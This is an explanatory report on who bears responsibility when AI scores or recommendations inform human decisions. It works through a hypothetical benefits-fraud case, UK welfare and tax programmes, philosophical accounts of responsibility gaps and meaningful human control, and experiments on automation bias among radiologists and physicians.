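# Responsibility when AI outputs inform human and institutional decisions

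## What does it mean for an AI output to inform a decision?

An AI output informs a decision when a person takes it into account but formally makes the final decision themselves. The output may be a score, ranking, recommendation, analysis or draft, and the term *AI advice* covers all of these. The *decider* is the person who makes the final decision after seeing the advice. Doctors, judges, recruiters and benefits officials now often decide this way. If the decision harms someone, several people and organisations have usually contributed to it, and "responsible" can mean something different for each.

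In a hypothetical case, a caseworker at a benefits agency opens a claim and sees a fraud-risk score of 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a prompt beneath it to suspend payment. The agency allows eight minutes for each claim. She reads the file, notices three changes of address in a year, finds nothing that clears the claimant, and suspends his payments. He has done nothing wrong. He moved because his tenancies were short, and he cannot pay his rent without the benefit.

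### From prediction to execution

The case contains four events: a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and an execution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates them because each raises its own question, and different people can answer each question.

The model's prediction is a score of 0.82. If its scores are accurate probabilities, about 82 of every 100 claims with this score are fraudulent and 18 are honest. This claim may be one of the 18, in which case the score was still accurate. Or the score may be too high for people like this claimant. In either case, the score doesn't determine what anyone should do about his claim.

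The recommendation is the prompt to suspend. The agency chose the threshold above which the prompt appears, say a 0.75 probability of fraud, and chose suspension over a letter asking for documents. If F is the harm from leaving a fraudulent claim in payment, W is the harm from suspending an honest one, and p is the probability of fraud, then suspension does less harm on average when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is when p exceeds W / (W + F). An agency that sets the threshold at 0.75 therefore acts as if a wrongful suspension were three times as bad as a missed fraud, whether or not anyone there discussed the ratio. A more accurate model would not settle what the ratio should be.

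The decision is the caseworker's choice to follow the prompt. Darapaneni and colleagues would ask whether she exercised judgement or acted by reflex, and whether she could actually have overridden the prompt. The execution occurs when the payment system stops the money. At that stage, it matters whether the agency had the authority to stop the payment and how fast it can reverse the suspension, since a three-day suspension does far less damage than a three-month one. In practice the stages can merge, and European law sometimes treats a score as the decision itself when the decider relies on it heavily enough.

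Real programmes arrange the stages differently. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from Britain's welfare ministry, describes a model that estimates the probability of fraud in requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides without seeing a risk rating or being told that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in cases from a control group. The prediction still affects claimants because it determines who gets a closer look. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the department's own analysis showed the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals, who were then more likely to have to find extra evidence.

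In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used airline data to look for Child Benefit claimants who had left the country. It did this by matching records rather than by using a learned score. Staff suspended payments as soon as they opened an enquiry, before asking for proof of residence. They opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout. In *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases investigated proved ineligible, while 59% proved eligible or were dropped after a check of employment records.

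### The parties

At least three organisations shaped what the caseworker sees on the screen. The *developer* built the model by training it on the agency's closed fraud investigations. The *vendor*, often the same company as the developer, sold the agency the model and the software that displays the score. The agency is the *deployer*, which means it uses the system in its own decisions. It also set the threshold, the wording of the prompt and the eight minutes. The caseworker is the decider. The claimant is the person affected, and he had no say in any of these choices.

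People in many fields now use AI in their work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians use at least one AI application in their practice and 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis. More than 60% of the US federal judges who answered a December 2025 survey had used an AI tool in judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), though only 112 of the 502 judges in the sample replied. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in the same month, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Many of the medical and recruiting uses are clerical, such as drafting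 visit notes or scheduling interviews, so the totals overstate how often AI advice bears on a decision about a particular person.

### Kinds of responsibility

Arguments about who is responsible for a wrongful suspension often go wrong because people mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. It then divides moral responsibility into owing an explanation of one's reasons and deserving blame. Adding two facts to the case helps show how someone can bear one kind of responsibility without another. The developer trained the model on old investigations that had singled out people who moved often. The vendor's managers learned from a trial that scores were too high for such people, and kept quiet.

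| Kind | What it means | Where it could fall in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of the harm, perhaps one of many | The developer, which trained the model on skewed investigations |
| Answerability | Being the one from whom others can rightly demand reasons for a decision | The caseworker, who chose to suspend |
| Moral blame | Deserving censure for falling short of a standard of care | The vendor's managers, who knew of the fault and hid it |
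| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty | The agency, as the caseworker's employer |
| Forward-looking duty | Having the task of preventing the harm | The senior official in charge of fraud checks, who could change the threshold or the time limit |

Causation is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The score meets this condition, and so do the threshold, the time limit, the caseworker's click and the claimant's own moves. The AI system can also be a cause in this sense, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be liable or blameworthy, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

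They also treat causation as necessary but never sufficient for liability. However, causation is not always necessary. As *What's my role?* (2024) points out, the law can hold people vicariously responsible for harm they contributed nothing to, as it may hold an employer responsible for an employee's wrong.

A person can also be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. The caseworker may owe the claimant her reasons and have decent ones: the addresses, the score, and the lack of any explanation in the file for the moves. If those reasons hold up, she has answered for the decision and deserves no blame for it. Sometimes people demand reasons from someone who has none to give. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed bank staff who had to explain loan refusals issued by an automated system. Customers asked the staff because they were sitting across the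 desk, but the staff often could not find out why the system had refused.

The forward-looking duty gets less attention than blame after a scandal, but the Child Benefit programme shows the harm that can follow when no one holds that duty. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the enquiry. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had appointed no single senior owner for the programme and that operational staff had made the change without a formal risk assessment. No one person was responsible for considering how the change would affect eligible families. HMRC reinstated a simpler check within weeks of the first problems, and by April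 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which adds the question of whom a party is responsible *to*. In the benefits case, that is above all the claimant. It matters to him which kind of responsibility anyone accepts, because an explanation will not pay his rent. Even if he is compensated, the same thing could happen to the next person who moves three times in a year.

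### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), most regard each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. The *control condition* requires that the person had enough control over what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives one standard reading of this, that they could have done otherwise. The *knowledge condition* requires that they were aware of what they were doing. Most philosophers treat the conditions as separate, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list several who count knowledge as part of control.

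Awareness can concern four things: the action itself, the features that make it wrong, its consequences, and the alternatives. The caseworker knows that she is stopping a payment, and she can foresee that this may cause hardship. If she understands the score, she also knows that nearly one in five such suspensions will affect an honest person. She does not know that this claimant is honest, the fact that makes the suspension wrong. Whether she knows of an alternative, such as asking for documents first, depends on what the agency has told her and what options the screen shows.

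Ignorance does not always excuse a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man at a fitness centre who presses a button, believing it to be a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If he had thrown away the centre's instruction booklet unread, his ignorance might be his own fault, because he had a duty to inform himself. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier lapse a "benighting act". The caseworker might likewise be to blame for her ignorance if the vendor had disclosed the fault after all, the agency had sent round a warning about people who move often, and she had deleted it unread.

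Philosophers disagree about how much blame follows. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that a person is to blame for a benighting act only if they were aware at the time that it was wrong. Few people who delete a memo think they are doing wrong, so on this view the caseworker is probably not to blame, and neither are many other people we ordinarily blame. Critics reply that she is to blame if she could and should have realised what she was risking. Zimmerman's view is awkward for institutions that rely on AI advice, because staff could escape blame by never thinking about the advice. But even on the critics' view, the caseworker cannot be at fault for missing a warning if nobody sent one.

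### Why the power to refuse settles little

The caseworker's screen also has a button that continues the payment, and no rule forbids her to press it. The button proves that the agency permitted her to refuse, but not that the decision was hers, as the agency might claim. Whether she had real control depends on what refusing would have required of her and what consequences it would have had.

The 16 workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed in US healthcare, finance and management differed sharply on this point. Radiologists described overriding the AI as a routine part of their job. A recruiting director, who was equally free to disagree, said that once the system had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers still answer for outcomes after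 authority has shifted to the system. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that the same formal freedom can be much easier to use in one workplace than in another. If the caseworker can accept the prompt with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature to refuse it, eight minutes may be enough time only to accept.

Porter and colleagues propose criteria for judging such arrangements before anything goes wrong. A duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. "Catch the model's mistakes" fails these criteria if the caseworker has no time to telephone the claimant, or if her manager rates her by the number of claims she closes. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a reviewer at a lender approves about 300 AI proposals a day, which over an eight-hour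 day leaves 96 seconds for each, compared with the caseworker's eight minutes.

The power to refuse helps even less to meet the knowledge condition. It gives the caseworker no reason to think that this score of 0.82 is misleading. People also tend to follow automated advice and discount the evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. Hiding the score, as the Department for Work and Pensions does, keeps it from swaying the decider, but an employee who does not know that a model made the referral cannot allow for the fact that the model refers too many older claimants.

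Deciders can still be to blame. In another version of the case, the file contains the three short tenancy agreements, which take two minutes to read, and the screen offers a one-click request for documents. The caseworker skips the file and suspends the payments because the score is high. The score, the time limit and the button are the same as before, but now she could have acted otherwise and could easily have known better.

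## Is the person who makes the final call responsible for it?

On almost any view, a caseworker is to blame for a wrongful suspension if she skipped a file she had time to read. Philosophers disagree about the more common case, in which she reads what she can, follows the score and turns out to be wrong. Some hold her responsible because the decision was hers. Others think nobody is responsible, or that she takes the blame for a system other people control.

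### The decider as the user of a tool

The oldest view is that an AI system is a tool and its user is responsible for what she does with it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes the rule people ordinarily apply to machines, then argues that it fails. Under this rule, the operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is defective. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is. The operating manual marks the boundary between the operator's responsibility and the manufacturer's. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on.

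AI advice seems to fit this rule even better than a candle does, because advice has no effect on the claimant until someone acts on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an example that supports the view. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, since he knew it was random and chose to rely on it. The caseworker who suspends payments because of a number has also chosen how to decide. The view is also attractive in practice because it gives the claimant one identifiable person to ask for reasons and gives that person a motive to be careful.

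However, the caseworker may know very little about how the score behaves, whereas everyone knows how a coin does. She also didn't choose the score, which the agency put on her screen. Matthias accepts that responsibility shrinks with control. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody holds the technician responsible.

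A defender of the tool view can reply that the caseworker should have learned about the score before relying on it. Van den Hoven argues that pilots have a similar duty to check, before flying, that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he is responsible because of that earlier lapse. But a pilot depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of what he knows about the aircraft, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must make such checks possible. In the benefits case, the caseworker could ask the vendor all the right questions and still not learn about the fault, because the vendor's managers are hiding it.

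### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that with some machines nobody can meet the knowledge and control conditions. A learning machine changes the rules it follows while it is in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. It would therefore be unjust to hold either responsible. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines. The result is a *responsibility gap*, a growing class of harms for which it seems someone should be responsible, though no one meets the conditions.

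One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift was working properly, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

Another example, closer to AI advice, is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places without experts and would be unnecessary if an expert were always available. Institutions that use AI advice do have a person review it, so his argument applies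 to them only if that person cannot really check the advice. Matthias thinks this happens when the machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast for her. A caseworker with eight minutes and no access to the data behind the score may be in that position.

The argument is weaker for a fraud model that stays fixed after training, because the agency can run it on thousands of closed claims and measure how often it makes mistakes and whom they affect. Matthias argues that this sort of knowledge does not help decide who is responsible because it cannot rule out errors, even if it shows that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. But people often blame one another for taking statistical risks. They blame a drunk driver for hitting a pedestrian even though he could not have predicted which one he would hit.

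### The case against a gap

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer developed this kind of reply in 2017. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, they argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Someone is reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they overlook a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Neither standard requires anyone to foresee the particular harm. An official who introduces a fraud model without testing it on honest claimants is negligent, even though he has never heard of the man who moved three times.

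The philosopher Daniel Tigard also denied in 2021 that there is a gap, but for a different reason. He argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that a gap seems to open when people look for only one of them. Even if nobody deserves blame for the suspension, someone may still owe the claimant an explanation, and someone may have a duty to correct the system. This is true, but it may not satisfy a claimant who wants to know who wronged him. If everyone involved took reasonable care, he cannot blame anyone for negligence or recklessness either.

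Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such responsibility gaps will occur and think society can live with them. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they draw a comparison with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller consider a gap acceptable if the risk is as low as technology allows, both in total and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that AI, unlike bridge engineering, does not yet have a settled standard of reasonable care. They also worry that engineers would end up deciding what is technologically feasible, and therefore whether they themselves are to blame. Courts used to let the medical profession define negligence in much the same way, but have been moving away from that practice.

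John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Whoever chooses must bear the guilt, pretend that the choice was easy, or pass it to another person, who then bears the guilt. If a machine chooses, nobody has to do any of these things. The argument has some force for choices like the hospital bed, but it applies poorly to AI advice, because a person still makes the decision and carries the burden. The choice in the benefits case was also not tragic, since a telephone call would have shown that the claimant was honest. An agency that called it tragic would be excusing its failure to make the call.

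### Moral crumple zones

Someone may be blamed for a harm even if nobody deserves the blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

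One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, along with the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to make things worse. Neither pilot could feel through his controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

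French investigators found several causes, including the frozen tubes, feedback from the cockpit systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks aviation rules encourage this focus. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If an accident arises from the handover itself, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

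The Paris Court of Appeal has since convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, finding them "solely and entirely responsible" on 21 May 2026, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found mistakes but no proof that the mistakes had caused the crash. The presiding appeal judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted. Airbus had known of problems with this type of tube since at least 2002, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). The appeal court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and both said they would appeal.

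Airbus continues to stress the crew's errors, and the crew did make some. Elish agrees that the pilots had enough information to recover from the stall, but argues that they received far more of the blame than their share of the control justified. She chose her cases to illustrate this pattern, so they cannot show how common it is, and she describes one case that did not follow it. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians escaped blame. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

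The caseworker's part in the error is likely to be discovered before the vendor's. The claimant will complain within days, and the agency's records will show that she suspended his claim, while the vendor's fault may take years to come out.

### Many hands

Even when investigators look beyond the operator, they may find that so many people contributed that it is hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands* in 1980, when writing about decisions by government officials. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. Her example was also the Therac-25, whose failure involved people from programmers to company executives. She identified three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for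 it.

Suppose nobody in the benefits case hid anything. The developer trained the model on the investigations the agency supplied. An official chose a threshold similar to those at other agencies, and a manager set the eight-minute limit to clear a backlog. Each was at most slightly careless, yet together they cost an honest man his rent money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes such cases more common. As public agencies automate, discretion passes from caseworkers to software engineers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and out of public view. Agencies also now exchange more data, so a claimant with a wrong address on his record may not know which agency to ask.

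People can still be responsible even when they are hard to identify. Thompson himself wanted to hold individual officials responsible for what they contributed. Institutions create some of the difficulty themselves. HMRC's Child Benefit programme, for example, had no single senior owner, though HMRC could have appointed one.

### Four gaps

For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, much of this debate goes wrong because people treat the responsibility gap as a single problem. They distinguish four:

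- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when the caseworker cannot tell the claimant why he scored 0.82.
- A *public accountability gap* exists when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because the vendor keeps the model secret.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. An engineer who thinks that fairness is the customer's concern is one example.

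Closing one gap may leave the others open. A compensation scheme would pay the claimant's rent without giving him an explanation. Software that explained the score would help the caseworker answer him, but it would not make anyone responsible for correcting the model. But the categories are broad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability gap" both for a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis and for engineers who never discuss the purpose of their work with one another, and these problems would need different remedies.

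### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose addressing all four gaps by designing systems for *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition. They deny that a person has control merely by being present. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but does not control it.

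Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "the process" to include machines, other people and institutional rules, and then set two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so its decisions should differ when those facts differ. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very successfully, but by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud model that gives high scores to everyone who moves often has a similar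 defect. To satisfy the condition, the agency would have to decide differently about honest and dishonest claimants who had both moved three times. The model need not do this alone, since a caseworker with time to read the tenancy agreements could tell the two apart.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must understand both. An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven fails this condition because programmers know the limits of a weapon but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits case would fail it in the same way if the vendor's managers know about the fault but leave the decisions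 to the agency, while the agency's caseworker accepts responsibility for the decisions but trusts the score.

People can still use a system that meets both the tracking and tracing conditions to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. They also admit that people who accept the tracking condition can disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about whose reasons matter. An agency under pressure to cut fraud may well disagree with a claimant who needs his rent money. One person is enough to meet the tracing condition, so a senior official could satisfy it while the caseworker still takes the blame.

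### Four variants of the benefits case

The table varies the benefits case to show where the positions disagree. In each variant, the caseworker follows the score and suspends an honest claimant's benefits. At the start, she can see the reasons for the score, has time to check them, knows the error rate and can refuse without penalty. Each row then takes away one of these advantages. None of the philosophers discusses this case, so the table applies their arguments to it. It leaves out moral crumple zones and many hands because those ideas concern where blame tends to fall and why it is hard to place, rather than who deserves it.

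| What changes | If the decider is responsible | If there is a gap | If there is no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen hides the reasons for the score | The caseworker, who could have relied on the file alone | No one, if nobody can find out the reasons | The official who chose a system that staff cannot question |
| There is no time to check | The caseworker, though less so | The manager who set the time limit | The manager who set the time limit |
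| Nobody knows the error rate | The caseworker, for trusting an untested score | No one | The agency, for failing to test it |
| The agency penalises refusals | The caseworker, unless the penalty is severe | The manager who set the penalty | The manager, and the caseworker too if the penalty is mild |

If the screen lists "three changes of address in a year" as the reason for the score, the caseworker can check the file and find the short tenancies. If it shows only 0.82, she can explain her own decision to the claimant but not the score. Matthias treats systems that nobody can inspect as a source of the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people can be culpable even when the system can't be explained, because an official who knows that a system is opaque and uses it anyway is responsible for that choice. This answers the question of blame well, but the claimant still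 has nobody who can tell him why he scored 0.82.

When a caseworker has no time to check claims with this score, suspending them all does less harm than continuing them all, if she weighs the harms as the agency's threshold does. For every 100 claims, suspension does 54 units of harm (18 honest claimants × 3), while continuation does 82 (one for each fraud). Refusing to suspend anyone, which may seem the careful choice, does less harm only if a wrongful suspension is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a missed fraud. Whatever she decides, the caseworker cannot tell which 18 claimants are honest, and only the manager can change that, by giving her more time. Even Matthias would have no reason to see a responsibility gap here, because the harm comes from a time limit and not from an unpredictable machine.

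The positions differ most over the error rate. If everyone knows it, and suspension is still the best policy available, perhaps nobody is to blame for this claimant's loss, just as nobody is when a well-built bridge collapses. But Simpson and Müller require the risk to be as low as possible for each person, and this model puts much of the risk on people who move often. If nobody knows the error rate because nobody measured it, Köhler and his colleagues can call the agency negligent. Their answer fails only if the agency tested the model carefully and the tests missed the fault, for example because a change in the rental market later made honest people move more often. If the agency was also watching for such changes and had not yet had time to notice this one, nobody was careless, and there is a real responsibility gap, though a much smaller one than Matthias describes.

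Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a thought experiment in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and says he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the choice. A manager who marks staff down for refusing prompts also creates the choice they face. But Jim's refusal would lead to more deaths, while the caseworker's refusal would help the claimant and harm only herself. If she has read the tenancy agreements and believes the claimant, a poor performance rating is a weak excuse for stopping his payments. The threat of dismissal is a better excuse. A penalty can also affect her earlier, by discouraging her from looking for reasons to doubt the score.

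### Does blame have a fixed total?

In several of these variants more than one party is at fault, but one party's fault does not in itself reduce another's blame. Suppose that the caseworker skipped a file she had time to read, and a month later it emerges that the vendor's managers had hidden the fault in the software. Their deceit makes them blameworthy, but it does not make her any less careless. It would reduce her blame only if it changed what she could have been expected to know or do, for instance if the vendor had assured her that the software had already checked the file. Compensation does roughly work by reducing what each party owes, since once one party has repaid the money the claimant lost, the others owe him nothing more for that loss.

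Total responsibility can also be zero, as it is when everyone took care. People's judgements do not seem to follow a fixed total either. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants felt less responsible when the system left them only one option, but did not hold its developer more responsible. So an agency that proves its caseworker was careless has shown only that she was also at fault, and it still has to answer for the threshold and the eight minutes.

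## Do people notice when the AI's advice is wrong?

Whether a caseworker is at fault for following a wrong score depends partly on how easily she could have noticed the error. In most experiments on this question, many people miss the AI's mistakes, often including experienced professionals. People also reject correct advice, which gets less attention but can do as much harm.

### Automation bias and its opposite

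Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an *error of commission* by acting on wrong advice, as the caseworker does when she suspends an honest claimant because of a high score. She makes an *error of omission* if she misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, she might approve a fraudulent claim that scored 0.10 without opening the file, which contains an obviously forged tenancy agreement. The suspended claimant will probably complain to the agency, but nobody will complain about the fraud.

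*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment on errors of omission. Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening service in Britain examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less at these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic.

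The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. The same profession can be prone to both. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier research that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. US judges often depart from it, and typically make worse decisions when they do. Police officers have followed wrong advice even when their task was to oversee the algorithm.

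*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff at a US child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This may be because they could compare the score with other information about the family.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

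| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a hospital's junior and senior radiologists could perform equally well for months without the hospital learning which of them could catch a wrong suggestion. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. However, Sánchez points out that no patient's care depended on the answers and that AI systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

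In two later experiments, wrong AI advice had little or no effect on the accuracy of the most experienced participants. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of cases in which residents chose the right next step fell from 77.3% to 45.3% for early-stage residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% for advanced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false alarms from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the false-alarm cases as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it, while very experienced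 readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times.

These groups were very small, which may explain some of the disagreement with Dratsch and colleagues. The size of the errors may also matter. The wrong estimates the residents saw were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the advanced residents typically rated their confidence in them at 1 out of 5. Smaller errors might have misled the advanced residents too.

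Doctors can also ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, for a diagnosis and its reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when this advice is wrong. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could ignore. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set with deliberate errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

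Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice on only three, so the loss on those three was probably larger.

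However, both this trial and the mammography experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, and neither had a group without advice. Some physicians who followed a wrong recommendation would have made a mistake anyway. They missed the help of good advice, but the wrong advice did not cause them to abandon a right answer. To distinguish them from physicians who would otherwise have been right, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone.

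### What people do with their own first answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) recorded these first answers in a study of 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physician judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

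Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The scores of 37 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one fell. But such an average combines two things, how often people accept good advice and how often they resist bad advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a separate measure for each in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out formally:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
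- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

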